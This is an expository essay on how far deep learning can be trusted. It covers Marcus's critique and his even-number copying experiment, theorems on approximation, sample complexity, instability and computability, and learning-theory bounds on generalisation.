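# How far deep learning can be trusted: evidence on robustness and generalisation

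## The claim that deep learning approximates well but cannot be fully trusted

Deep learning gets a computer to perform a task by fitting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples of that task. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, each layer feeding the next. Engineers adjust its numerical settings until its outputs on the examples come close to the wanted ones. The method became prominent in 2012 with a breakthrough in image recognition, and it now underlies speech recognition, machine translation and the language models behind chatbots. Its scores on standard tests are often excellent, but they do not settle whether its next answer can be trusted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "works well as an approximation, but its answers often cannot be fully trusted".

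### What a network computes, and what a test measures

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Without the curve, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer as a set of scores. An image classifier gives one score for each category, and a language model gives one for each possible next piece of text.

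Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The training program feeds in an example with a known right answer and measures how far off the output is. A procedure called back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. Marcus's example, a 2012 image classifier, had 60 million weights and learned from roughly a million labelled pictures in about a thousand categories. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising dogs, so any rule the system has is the function those weights compute.

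A big enough network can memorise its training examples, so engineers score it on a test set of examples held back from training. Good performance on inputs that were not in the training data is called generalisation. A course page from Oregon State University compares the training set to a textbook and the test set to an exam. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto define generalisation error, which the test set is used to estimate, as the average error on a new input. The test examples normally come from the same source as the training data, because the engineer split one collection in two. Slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute warn that a model that works on its test data may still fail on new test data, though a good test result is better evidence than a good training result.

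### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose the wanted function covers every number from 0 to 1. A network matches it exactly except on one interval of width 0.0001, where it is off by 1. The root-mean-square error, a standard kind of average, squares the error at every point, takes the mean and then the square root:

$$\sqrt{1^2 \times 0.0001} = 0.01$$

The worst-case error, meaning the largest error on any allowed input, is 1. The same network's error is therefore either 0.01 or 1, depending on which measure the tester uses.

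Random testing will not reliably find the flaw either. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs uniformly at random from the range has about a 90% chance of missing the bad interval and reporting an error of zero. With 10,000 draws, the chance is still about 37%. An adversary who searches for the flaw is more likely to find it, since changing an input by less than 0.0001 can turn an exact answer into one that is off by 1. That is a failure of robustness, which means keeping the right answer when the input or the conditions change in ways that should not matter. The average error also depends on the mix of inputs, so if they begin to come mainly from the bad interval, it climbs towards 1 even though the network has not changed.

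A network is an approximation in the sense that it computes a function close to the intended one, but the two are not guaranteed to agree on any given input.

### The argument of 2018

Marcus's paper, which other researchers attacked at once, lists ten concerns about deep learning. The ninth is headed by the claim that it approximates well but cannot be fully trusted. Marcus writes that deep learning systems are "quite good at some large fraction of a given domain ...". He cites image classifiers that mistook striped patterns for school buses and reading-comprehension systems that were misled by an added sentence, and he notes that four years of active research had produced no robust fix. The tenth concern is what this means for engineering. Borrowing a comparison from the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, Marcus writes that designers build an aircraft engine from simpler parts whose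 performance they can guarantee, whereas machine learning offers no comparable guarantees.

He presents the ninth concern as partly a result of the others, which include the method's need for large amounts of data and its dependence on a stable world. He thinks most of these concerns arise because networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples but break down on inputs outside what he calls the training space. His evidence for this pattern was two decades old when he wrote.

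### The network that returned 14 for 15

In 1997 Marcus trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input, using only even numbers as examples. He wrote each number in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, so that 15 was 1111 and 14 was 1110. The networks correctly copied the training examples and even numbers outside the training set, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on odd numbers every time, returning 14 when given 15.

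Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last digit was 0 in every example, and the arithmetic of training does the rest. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, sets out the rule by which back-propagation changes the weight between a sending unit *i* and an output unit *j*:

$$\text{change in weight} = \text{learning rate} \times \text{error signal at } j \times \text{activation of } i$$

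If the last input digit is always 0, the updates to the weights leading out of it are always multiplied by 0, so those weights keep their random starting values. The error signal at each output unit also depends only on that unit's own target and output. The last output unit has a target of 0 in every example, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the input. The other output units learn to copy their digits, but what they learn does not transfer to the last one. For the input 1111, the first three outputs are 1 and the last is 0, so the answer is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14.

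The network's induction from the data is reasonable, because two functions fit the even numbers equally well: "return x", and "return x if x is even, otherwise return x − 1". The network learns the second, whereas people pick the first without noticing that there was a choice. An ordinary test, with held-back numbers that were also even, would not have revealed this, because the network would have scored perfectly.

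The published version of the experiment used ten-digit numbers and a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. Marcus varied the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of hidden units and layers, but the network still got odd numbers wrong. In a follow-up, he first trained a network to copy all ten-digit numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It did not generalise reversal to odd numbers, which showed that the network needed examples with a 1 in the last position in the reversal task itself. From this, he defined an input as outside the training space if it contains any feature value, such as "1 in the last position", that never occurred in training.

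### How much the experiment proves

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), the psychologist Jeff Elman replied that this kind of failure is harmless and even lifelike, since cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop the neurons that respond to them. He cared more about whether networks can use familiar items in new combinations. He trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. With enough training, it predicted "boy" as an object, because the word otherwise behaved like "girl" and "Bob". Marcus did not dispute that networks generalise in this way, but he argued that this doesn't answer his objection, because copying requires a new output for each new input, and a network cannot get that output from a word's resemblance to familiar words.

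A different reply is that the puzzle is easy. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, report that many readers ridiculed the puzzle, and they give four ways to solve it. One is to swap the codes, writing the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1. The constant last digit then becomes an active input, so its weights get trained. They dismiss this as a hack because it fails when more than one digit has a fixed value. A better solution is convolution, a design common in image recognition that applies one small set of weights at every position. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared convolutional and fully connected networks on five-digit numbers. Averaged over 100 training runs, the fully connected network got 12% of the odd numbers right (presumably because its untrained weights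 sometimes started at helpful values), while the convolutional one got 100%.

That result refutes any claim that neural networks are inherently unable to copy an unseen digit. Marcus had already granted in 2018 that convolution solves this class of problem, but objected that the solution is not general. I think most readers of the experiment would agree that he has a point, because the designer supplied the missing knowledge that every digit position works the same way.

 

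In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019), larger hidden layers made no difference to whether networks generalised identity relations. Extra depth and a different data representation helped somewhat, and adding units designed for the purpose made generalisation almost perfect. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) attributes part of the difficulty to how symbols are encoded. When each symbol has its own input unit, a broad class of learning algorithms cannot extend identity to new symbols, but encodings that spread each symbol over several units allow partial success.

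Mitchell and colleagues solved the puzzle but still take it seriously. Training examples typically cover a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the data alone do not determine how a system should respond when inputs vary in ways the examples do not. The architecture, the encoding or a broader set of examples has to determine that. The experiment therefore shows how a system can be right throughout one range of inputs and wrong throughout another, but not how often this happens in modern systems.

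### A misjudged tool, on Marcus's own account

Marcus writes in the 2018 paper that deep learning is "just mathematics" and that none of the problems he lists comes from a flaw in the mathematics. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) likewise finds no flaw in the training algorithm that produced the answer 14, and says the data allow that answer. He thinks the trouble arises when people misjudge what the method is for. In his view, it excels at sorting inputs into a limited set of categories when data are plentiful and the test set closely resembles the training set. Outside those conditions, it suffers as any statistical technique does when its assumptions fail.

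The complaint about trust therefore depends on where people use the system. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argues that systems without solid ways of generalising beyond their training examples "cannot be trusted in open-ended domains". He has since applied the argument to language models, telling Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

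### Five claims that evidence can test

"Cannot be fully trusted" is too vague to check. It contains at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. Good average scores hide large individual errors. This is the plainest reading of Marcus's ninth concern.
2. Small changes to an input can cause such errors. The fooled classifiers are his evidence.
3. Performance falls away from the training data. This is the thesis about the training space.
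4. The system does not signal when it is wrong. Marcus never quite says so in 2018; the nearest he comes is to cite a paper whose title speaks of "High Confidence Predictions for Unrecognizable Images".
5. More data and larger models will not cure this. Marcus found that extra units and layers did not help his networks, and he saw no general solution within deep learning.

How much the other claims matter depends largely on whether the claim about signalling is true. If a system flagged its errors reliably, its users could pass the flagged cases to a person and trust the rest.

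The claim about distance from the training data is the hardest to make precise. Marcus's definition of the training space is exact for ten binary digits, but no definition is as exact for a language model trained on a vast body of text. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* asks what would still count as outside if "inside" includes every abstract recombination of existing texts, and complains that a critic can always declare a failure out of range afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues report a related objection to the 2018 paper from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who argued that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. For a fair test, researchers have to state in advance how the new inputs differ from the training data.

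Marcus also concedes that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. His claim concerns the finite amounts that engineers can get. It is therefore a prediction about later, larger systems as well as a criticism of the systems of his time, and those later systems can be used to test it.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this list. A proof covers every input, including those no tester would think to try, but only for networks and data that meet its assumptions. A controlled experiment can isolate a cause, as the one with even numbers did, but because the experimenter picks the conditions, it is weak evidence of how often users will meet the failure. Records from deployed systems help show how often failures happen and how much harm they do, but several causes usually act at once, and errors that nobody notices go unrecorded.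 Expert opinion is most useful where measurements are unavailable, especially on what larger models will do, but it remains a report of what informed people believe.

Proofs about neural networks are also easy to overinterpret. By the 1990s, some researchers were defending networks as models of the mind by citing theorems that networks can approximate any function. Marcus answered in 1998 that such theorems show what some network could represent, but not what a particular network will learn from particular examples.

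## What mathematics proves about neural networks as approximators

The theorems that Marcus discounted in 1998 are called universal approximation theorems. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) gives the standard version, which applies to any continuous function of *d* numbers on any bounded region of inputs, edges included. If the fixed curve inside each unit is continuous and is not a polynomial, then for any tolerance ε above zero, some neural network stays within ε of the function at every point of the region. A small ε therefore rules out large hidden errors anywhere in the region, but the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists.

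### What universal approximation leaves out

A small construction shows both why the theorem is true and what is missing from it. Most of the results below concern units whose curve is ρ(x) = max(0, x), known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Three such units make a "hat":

$$\Lambda(x) = M\left[\rho\left(x-y+\tfrac{1}{M}\right) - 2\rho(x-y) + \rho\left(x-y-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)\right]$$

The hat is zero except within 1/M of the point y, where it rises in a straight line to 1 and falls back. If hats are placed side by side and each is scaled to the target function's height at its peak, their sum is a chain of straight segments that follows the target. If the target is defined from 0 to 1 and never slopes more steeply than 1, then 51 hats spaced 0.02 apart keep the error within 0.01 everywhere. A tighter tolerance needs more hats. As Adcock and Dexter (2020) recall in *The gap between theory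 and practice in function approximation*, one hidden layer is enough, provided the number of units can grow without limit.

This construction sets the weights directly from the target's known heights at 51 points, without any training. In deep learning, those heights are the training data, and training has to search for the weights. The theorem does not establish how much data is needed or whether the search will succeed.

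In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) separate two conditions that deep learning has to meet. Networks must be able to approximate the function well, and some method must be able to recover the function from a fairly small number of samples. Most earlier theory dealt with approximation, where networks match or beat virtually every classical tool. Grohs and Voigtlaender asked how much of that advantage remains when all the information about the function comes from samples.

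### How many samples a guarantee needs

Functions can be classified by how easily networks approximate them. A function belongs to the class with exponent α if, for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(-α) of it everywhere. With α = 2, for example, 100 weights are enough to bring the error to 0.0001. A large α therefore means that small networks can approximate the function closely.

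In this setting, a learning method evaluates the unknown function at m points, which it may pick at random, and returns an estimate of it. The method can use unlimited computing time. This definition covers stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, and any other method that learns from samples.

The proof depends on how few weights a network needs to build a narrow bump. In *d* dimensions, the network adds up *d* hat functions, one for each coordinate, subtracts *d* − 1 and clips the total to lie between 0 and 1. The resulting function is zero outside a small cube. Three layers are enough, and a narrower bump does not need more weights.

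Dividing the input space, a cube with sides of length 1, into 2m equal cells leaves at least m cells without a sample, because the m sample points can fall in at most m of them. If every sampled value is zero, the unknown function might be zero everywhere, or it might have a bump, pointing up or down, inside an empty cell. All these functions produce identical data, so the method returns the same guess for all of them. For either the upward or the downward bump, that guess is off at the peak by at least the bump's height. Random sampling doesn't help, because if the bump sits in a randomly chosen cell, m samples miss it at least half the time.

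The remaining question is how tall a hidden bump can be. However large α is, the class contains bumps of some fixed slope, and taking that slope to be 1 makes a bump about as tall as it is wide. When 2m cells fill the cube, each is roughly m^(-1/d) wide, so no method can guarantee a worst-case error much below m^(-1/d). Turned round, a guarantee of ε needs at least on the order of

$$m = \varepsilon^{-d}$$

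samples. Smaller values of α allow steeper bumps and make matters worse, and if the number of layers is unlimited, no rate of improvement holds across the whole class.

Average error behaves differently, because a narrow bump hardly affects it. When *d* = 10, a bump 0.1 wide and 0.1 tall occupies one ten-billionth of the cube, so missing it adds at most 0.1 × √(10^(-10)), or one millionth, to the root-mean-square error. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that, in any dimension, some method makes this average error (the L2 error) shrink at least about as fast as m^(-1/(2+2/α)). For large α, that rate is nearly m^(-1/2).

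With *d* = 10, a target error of 0.1 and all constants set to one, the worst-case guarantee requires 10^10 (ten billion) samples, and the average-error guarantee requires about 100. Tightening the target to 0.01 raises these figures to 10^20 and 10,000. The figure of 100 is a best case that assumes a very large α. At α = 1, the guaranteed rate is m^(-1/4), so an error of 0.1 requires 10,000 samples. The theorem also does not establish whether the method that achieves these rates would finish in a reasonable time.

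A harsher version of the same bound applies to neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input. If a program represents a temperature field by its values at 1,000 points, then *d* is 1,000, and approximability alone cannot give a useful worst-case guarantee.

Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree n in *d* variables has roughly n^d coefficients. For functions that such polynomials approximate to within about n^(-α), the error therefore falls as N^(-α/d), where N is the number of coefficients. Classical results show that the error can fall at the same rate in the number of samples. In ten dimensions with α = 5, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 samples, again with constants set to one, and smoother functions take fewer. Polynomials are not better in general, because the functions they approximate quickly must be very smooth and so cannot have narrow bumps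 of significant height. Networks approximate a much richer class of functions, which is hard to learn because it is so rich.

Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their findings "disqualify deep learning based methods for problems where high uniform accuracy is desired". This conclusion applies when all that is known about the function is that networks approximate it well. In that case, every other method of learning from samples fails too. Polynomials do better only when the function is also known to be smooth. Under the same condition, limiting the number of layers does not help as long as there are at least three, and neither does weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small.

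### The gap that experimenters had already found

Adcock and Dexter had encountered the problem a year earlier and named it the gap between theory and practice. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on functions with known formulas, some smooth and some with jumps, using up to about 1,000 random samples. They repeated each test 20 times with fresh samples and measured the average error on a much larger set of points, more than 1.8 million in eight dimensions. For comparison, they used compressed sensing, which fits the samples with a combination of only a few polynomials chosen from about 3,000 candidates.

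Even on extremely smooth functions, the networks typically reached no more than four correct digits, while the polynomial method reliably reached six or seven. Double-precision arithmetic improved some of the results but did not remove the limit. Very large networks sometimes fitted the training samples almost as closely as the computer's arithmetic allowed, but still overfitted badly between them.

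Universal approximation holds equally for networks trained by different procedures, but the choice of procedure made a large difference to whether training succeeded. On one function of a single variable, none of 20 networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent reached the target training error within 50,000 passes through the data. With Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step sizes, all 20 reached it in under 14,000 passes.

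These experiments and the later theorem point to different causes, although the theorem is often described as proving what the experiments had found. In the theorem, the samples lack information that any method would need. In the tests on smooth functions, the polynomial method got two or three more digits of accuracy from about the same number of samples, so the samples contained the information but training failed to extract it. A better training method could in principle close that part of the gap, but it could not reveal a bump in a cell that nobody sampled.

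The networks approximated functions with jumps poorly, and did worse as the dimension grew, but they still reached some accuracy, which the polynomial method did not. Adcock and Dexter warn that they tested one family of architectures with one kind of loss, and that some of the many possible variations would undoubtedly do better.

### Accurate networks that a tiny change defeats

Besides too few samples, another obstacle is instability, where tiny changes to some inputs produce wrong answers. A network can be unstable even if it answers every training and test example correctly. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for certain yes-or-no classification problems, every accurate network of a given size is unstable, but that larger networks exist that are both accurate and stable.

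The construction is easy to follow in two dimensions. The true label depends only on the first coordinate, which is divided into stripes. In one version, the label is 0 between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on, with the stripes getting narrower without end. The examples come from the interiors of the stripes. Their second coordinate doesn't affect the true label, but it is 0 for every example labelled 0 and a tiny positive number δ for every example labelled 1.

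A small network can get every example right by dividing the second coordinate by δ and ignoring the stripes. The second coordinate is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. The rule that Marcus's networks learned from even numbers failed in the same way.

Setting the second coordinate of every example to 0 exposes the shortcut. This changes each input by at most δ and leaves the true labels unchanged, but all the examples now lie on one line, with labels that alternate along it. A ReLU network's output along a line consists of straight pieces, and the size of the network limits how many. With one hidden layer of 10 units, the output has at most 11 pieces, so it can cross the halfway mark between 0 and 1 at most 11 times. Classifying 100 examples with alternating labels correctly requires 99 crossings. A network of that size must therefore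 get many of the shifted examples wrong, whatever its weights are.

The argument covers all possible weights, so it holds however the network is trained. Adding deliberately altered examples to the training data is a common defence, but it cannot produce a network that is both accurate and stable here, and neither can more data of the same kind. To be both, the network has to grow with the number of examples.

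Bastounis and colleagues present this as an explanation of why real image classifiers are so easy to fool, and as a sign that no remedy exists while engineers keep the architecture fixed. The numbers in the theorem make that reading doubtful. Instability is certain only once the number of examples exceeds a quantity that grows with the 3/2 power of the product of the layer widths, each increased by one. For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, and with the constant set to one, that is about 10^30 examples. The stable network in the theorem also has a small safety margin, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and the constant again set to one, the network tolerates changes of at most 10^(-12), which are too small for a digital photograph with 256 brightness levels to record.

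The proof shows that a network can achieve perfect test results by relying on a feature that is predictive but fragile, and that no ordinary test will reveal this reliance. Experiments must determine whether image classifiers fail for this reason.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Bastounis and colleagues use the same stripes to prove that, for some training sets, a network with the lowest possible training error exists, yet any algorithm, even a randomised one with unlimited time, can fail to compute it with probability arbitrarily close to 1/2. This holds even when the algorithm only has to output the network's values on the training examples.

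The result assumes that the algorithm can read its inputs to any finite number of digits, but never exactly. This is a reasonable model of computing with real numbers, since a computer cannot store even 1/3 exactly in binary. In the striped problem, a network of the fixed size can fit every label if δ is positive, however small, but not if δ is exactly 0. The two cases require different outputs, but an algorithm that has read a million zeros after the decimal point of δ still cannot distinguish them.

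Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove a similar result for a standard task in scientific computing: recovering an image or signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns, as a magnetic resonance scanner does. The usual approach is to look for the simplest signal that fits the measurements. A network that carries out this recovery always exists, but whether an algorithm can compute it depends on how many correct digits one wants, as the preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* sets out. For some classes of problem, no training algorithm can reliably reach a certain level of accuracy. A lower level is reachable but may need arbitrarily much training data, and a small, fixed amount of data is enough for a level lower still. The problems are well-conditioned, so the difficulty does not come from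 an unusually sensitive task.

The barrier to accuracy can occur at any digit. In a numerical test, the three researchers trained two kinds of network on three versions of such a problem. The errors were about 0.3, about 0.003 and at most 0.000003, depending on the version. An error of 0.3 would be ruinous in most uses, but few people would notice an error in the sixth decimal place. The theorem shows that barriers exist at every level of accuracy, but it doesn't show where the barrier lies for a given scanner.

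There are two good reasons not to read too much into these results. First, Grohs and Voigtlaender point out, about earlier work of this kind, that no algorithm working from inexact measurements can solve such problems, so the limitation is not really specific to neural networks. Second, an algorithm that cannot find the best weights may still find a good function. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can find the loss-minimising weights for a certain shallow network, but adds that this does not rule out approximating the function the network computes. Engineers rarely need the best possible weights, and a network with quite different weights may perform as well.

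### Systems that unlimited data does not reveal

In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) show that some questions cannot be settled however much data is available. They study systems, such as a swinging pendulum or a flowing liquid, that move from one state to the next by an unknown rule F. The data are pairs, each consisting of a state and its successor.

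Their object of study is the Koopman operator, written K, which turns any measurement g of the system into the same measurement one step later:

$$[Kg](x) = g(F(x))$$

The operator is linear even when the system is not, so mathematicians can break its behaviour into simple components. The most useful components are measurements that the operator multiplies by a fixed number λ. After n steps, the operator has multiplied such a measurement by λ^n, so the measurement grows, decays or oscillates at a steady rate. Mathematicians find the system's lasting patterns by finding these rates.

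For some systems, no sequence of algorithms converges to the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit, and the chance of success cannot exceed 50%. The proof works by changing the system in ways that still fit all the data so far, much as a bump can go undetected in an unsampled cell. The result holds even for some smooth systems on simple surfaces such as a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut.

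Learning from unlimited data can involve one limit or several. Estimating a system's average energy takes one, because the running average converges as observation continues. Other properties take several limits in a fixed order, such as observing for an unlimited time and only then increasing the number of quantities measured. Such problems are solvable in principle, but one typically cannot tell from the data when to stop one process and move on to the next. In The Brighter Side's *Scientists reveal limits of AI*, which reports that the work has now appeared in *Nature Communications*, Colbrook says the common assumption that "if we just collect more data, learning will eventually work" is often wrong.

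Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce fluently. The connection is an analogy: a language model, like a dynamical system, proceeds one step at a time, and small changes to a prompt can lead to different outputs. But the impossibility theorems concern the recovery of Koopman components from data, which need not be involved when a model gets a date or a name wrong.

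### What follows for images and text

These theorems all concern the worst case, either over a very broad class of functions or over problems that mathematicians built for the purpose. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If image recognition needed as many examples as the Grohs and Voigtlaender bound, an error of 0.1 would take 10^150,528 labelled photographs, but the 2012 classifier that Marcus discusses learned from about a million.

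The theorem concerns a guarantee that would have to cover every possible setting of the pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and every function that networks approximate well, including those with bumps hidden in the static. Photographs fill a tiny part of that space, and the rule that links them to their labels is presumably far more regular than functions in that class have to be, so the theorem does not rule out learning to recognise them. Universal approximation cannot by itself explain why deep learning works, because image recognition would then be out of reach. The explanation has to include some further regularity in photographs and some way in which the architecture or the training exploits it. Nobody has proved what that regularity is, so nobody can use it to issue a guarantee.

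Worst-case error is also a poor measure for classification. A label jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two categories, but a ReLU network's output is continuous, so it must be wrong by about 1/2 or more somewhere near the boundary. This error is harmless if the boundary is in the right place and few pictures fall near it. The distance from an ordinary picture to the nearest one the classifier gets wrong matters more.

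The theorems apply even less directly to text. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite list, and no change to the input can be smaller than one token. The network converts tokens into lists of numbers, but a user cannot make arbitrarily small changes to those numbers. Results about such changes therefore do not apply directly to a chatbot's input. The general lesson about unsampled cells still applies, because no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

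The mathematics therefore only partly supports the claim that good averages hide large errors. It proves that samples alone cannot rule out such errors, but not that they exist.

### Ways round the barriers

Several of the same mathematicians have also proved positive results, usually by adding an assumption. Adcock and Dexter call theirs a practical existence theorem, because it guarantees a training procedure as well as a network. For analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their own power series around every point, they prove that a certain architecture, trained with a certain loss, matches the polynomial method's exponentially falling error with the same number of samples. They build the network to imitate polynomials, so it performs no better than they do and also does badly on functions with jumps. They gain the guarantee by giving up the flexibility that made networks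 attractive, and how far a network can have both remains an open question.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen take a similar approach to image recovery, with the extra assumption that any two images of the expected kind that differ substantially also produce clearly different measurements. Otherwise, no method could recover both images accurately and remain stable to noise. The assumption holds with high probability for certain ways of sampling in medical imaging. Where it holds, an algorithm can compute networks, called FIRENETs, that are provably accurate and stable. Their error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level that depends on the noise and on how well the image fits the expected kind.

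For dynamical systems, the remedy is to check each answer. Extended dynamic mode decomposition, a widely used method, produces many false rates on the Duffing oscillator, a textbook model of a nonlinear spring. Adding more measured quantities does not make the method converge. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko use the same data but compute how closely the measurement paired with each candidate rate follows that rate, and they keep the candidates with small errors. Their method converges under conditions that many physical systems meet, and it gives an error bound for its results. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026), a follow-up, extends this approach to certified forecasts.

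Quantisation, which restricts numbers to a finite list of values, is a more practical answer to the non-computability results. Digital hardware does this anyway. If a pixel can take only 256 brightness levels, a reading of 17 is exactly 17, and there is no ambiguity between zero and almost zero. If each weight is also limited to 256 values, there are finitely many networks of a given size, and an algorithm can try them all on the training set and keep the best.

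That restores computability only in principle. The 2012 classifier had 60 million weights, and allowing 256 values for each gives about 10^144,000,000 candidate networks, too many to search. Rounding also changes the problem, since two inputs that round to the same value get the same answer even if their true labels differ. The network with the lowest error on the training examples may still be unstable, because nothing in the search prevents its answer from changing when a single pixel changes by one brightness level.

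## What learning theory guarantees about unseen data

Guaranteeing a limit on average error takes far fewer samples than guaranteeing a limit on the worst-case error, which Grohs and Voigtlaender studied. The number of test cases needed to estimate an average does not depend on the number of input variables or on how the system works internally.

### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a tester draws n cases independently from one source and scores each as 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error rate is at least t away from the true one:

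$$P\left(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence. For 10,000 cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured error of 5% means a true error between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

A different calculation works better for rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use the general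 version of this calculation, which handles any number of failures. They point out that no tighter limit is possible, so a tester who knows only how many trials failed cannot show the same thing with fewer trials.

Both calculations assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the test cases and that nobody used the test cases to choose the system. If an engineer scores 1,000 systems on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, the margin that covers all of them is about 2.3 points instead of 1.4. The guarantee applies only to the average, so the system may still be wrong every time on some rare kind of input.

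### Why generalisation was a puzzle

Training also chooses a system by its score on data, but from a far larger set of candidates. The 2012 image classifier has 60 million weights, which at 32 bits each allow 2^1,920,000,000 possible networks. With a million training pictures, the margin that covers all of them is about 2,600 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it allows an error at least as large as guessing would produce.

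Classical learning theory bases its guarantees on how flexible a class of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can fit whatever their labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Either measure gives a useful guarantee if the class is too rigid to fit noise.

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard convolutional networks could fit them. Networks of the same kind, trained on the true labels, classify new images well. Any measure that depends only on the architecture's flexibility has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain why one network generalises and the other does not.

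In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found cases where uniform convergence fails to give a useful guarantee. This strategy bounds the gap between training error and true error for a whole set of networks at once, and in these cases it fails even when the set includes only the networks that training actually produces. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and it classified nearly all new points correctly. They then moved every training point onto the other sphere and relabelled it to match. The result is an ordinary sample from the same source, yet the network misclassified every point. A uniform bound has to cover that pairing of network and sample, so it comes out close to 100% even though the true error is tiny.

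### Simple solutions among many

Other researchers studied why training finds a good solution when so many bad ones fit the training data equally well. Much of this work concerns double descent, in which a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises as it begins to fit noise, and then falls again once it is big enough to fit the training data exactly.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Fitting n examples with n weights usually leaves a single exact solution, whose predictions may swing wildly between noisy points. With more weights than examples, infinitely many solutions fit. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and adding weights can make that sum smaller. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, plots the same curve for a linear model and for the image classifier ResNet-18,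 and traces the effect to physics papers from 1989.

Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. Wilson reproduces it with a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The penalty keeps the polynomial's weights on high powers close to zero when the data lie near a straight line, but the polynomial still uses those weights to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. A Gaussian process, a method much older than modern deep learning, also reproduces the result of Zhang and colleagues on images with partly altered labels. It fits every label, including the wrong ones, but its accuracy on new images declines steadily as the share of wrong labels grows, so the overfitting is not entirely benign.

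Wilson concludes that neither phenomenon is peculiar to deep learning or especially mysterious. A model can be as flexible as one likes, provided that something makes it prefer simple solutions. He does think networks are unusual in other ways, such as their ability to learn which inputs count as similar. He calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer simpler solutions more strongly. The training procedure may not be the main reason. In work he cites, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data, and the results were competitive with those of ordinary training.

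### Guarantees from compression

A preference for simplicity can be turned into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each possible network h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

If there is only one candidate, P(h) is 1 and the formula reduces to the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. The useful choice is to halve P(h) for every extra bit in the network's compressed file. The margin then depends on the size of the file, not the number of weights. With 50,000 training examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of about 8 points. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the idea to networks drawn at random from a learned distribution.

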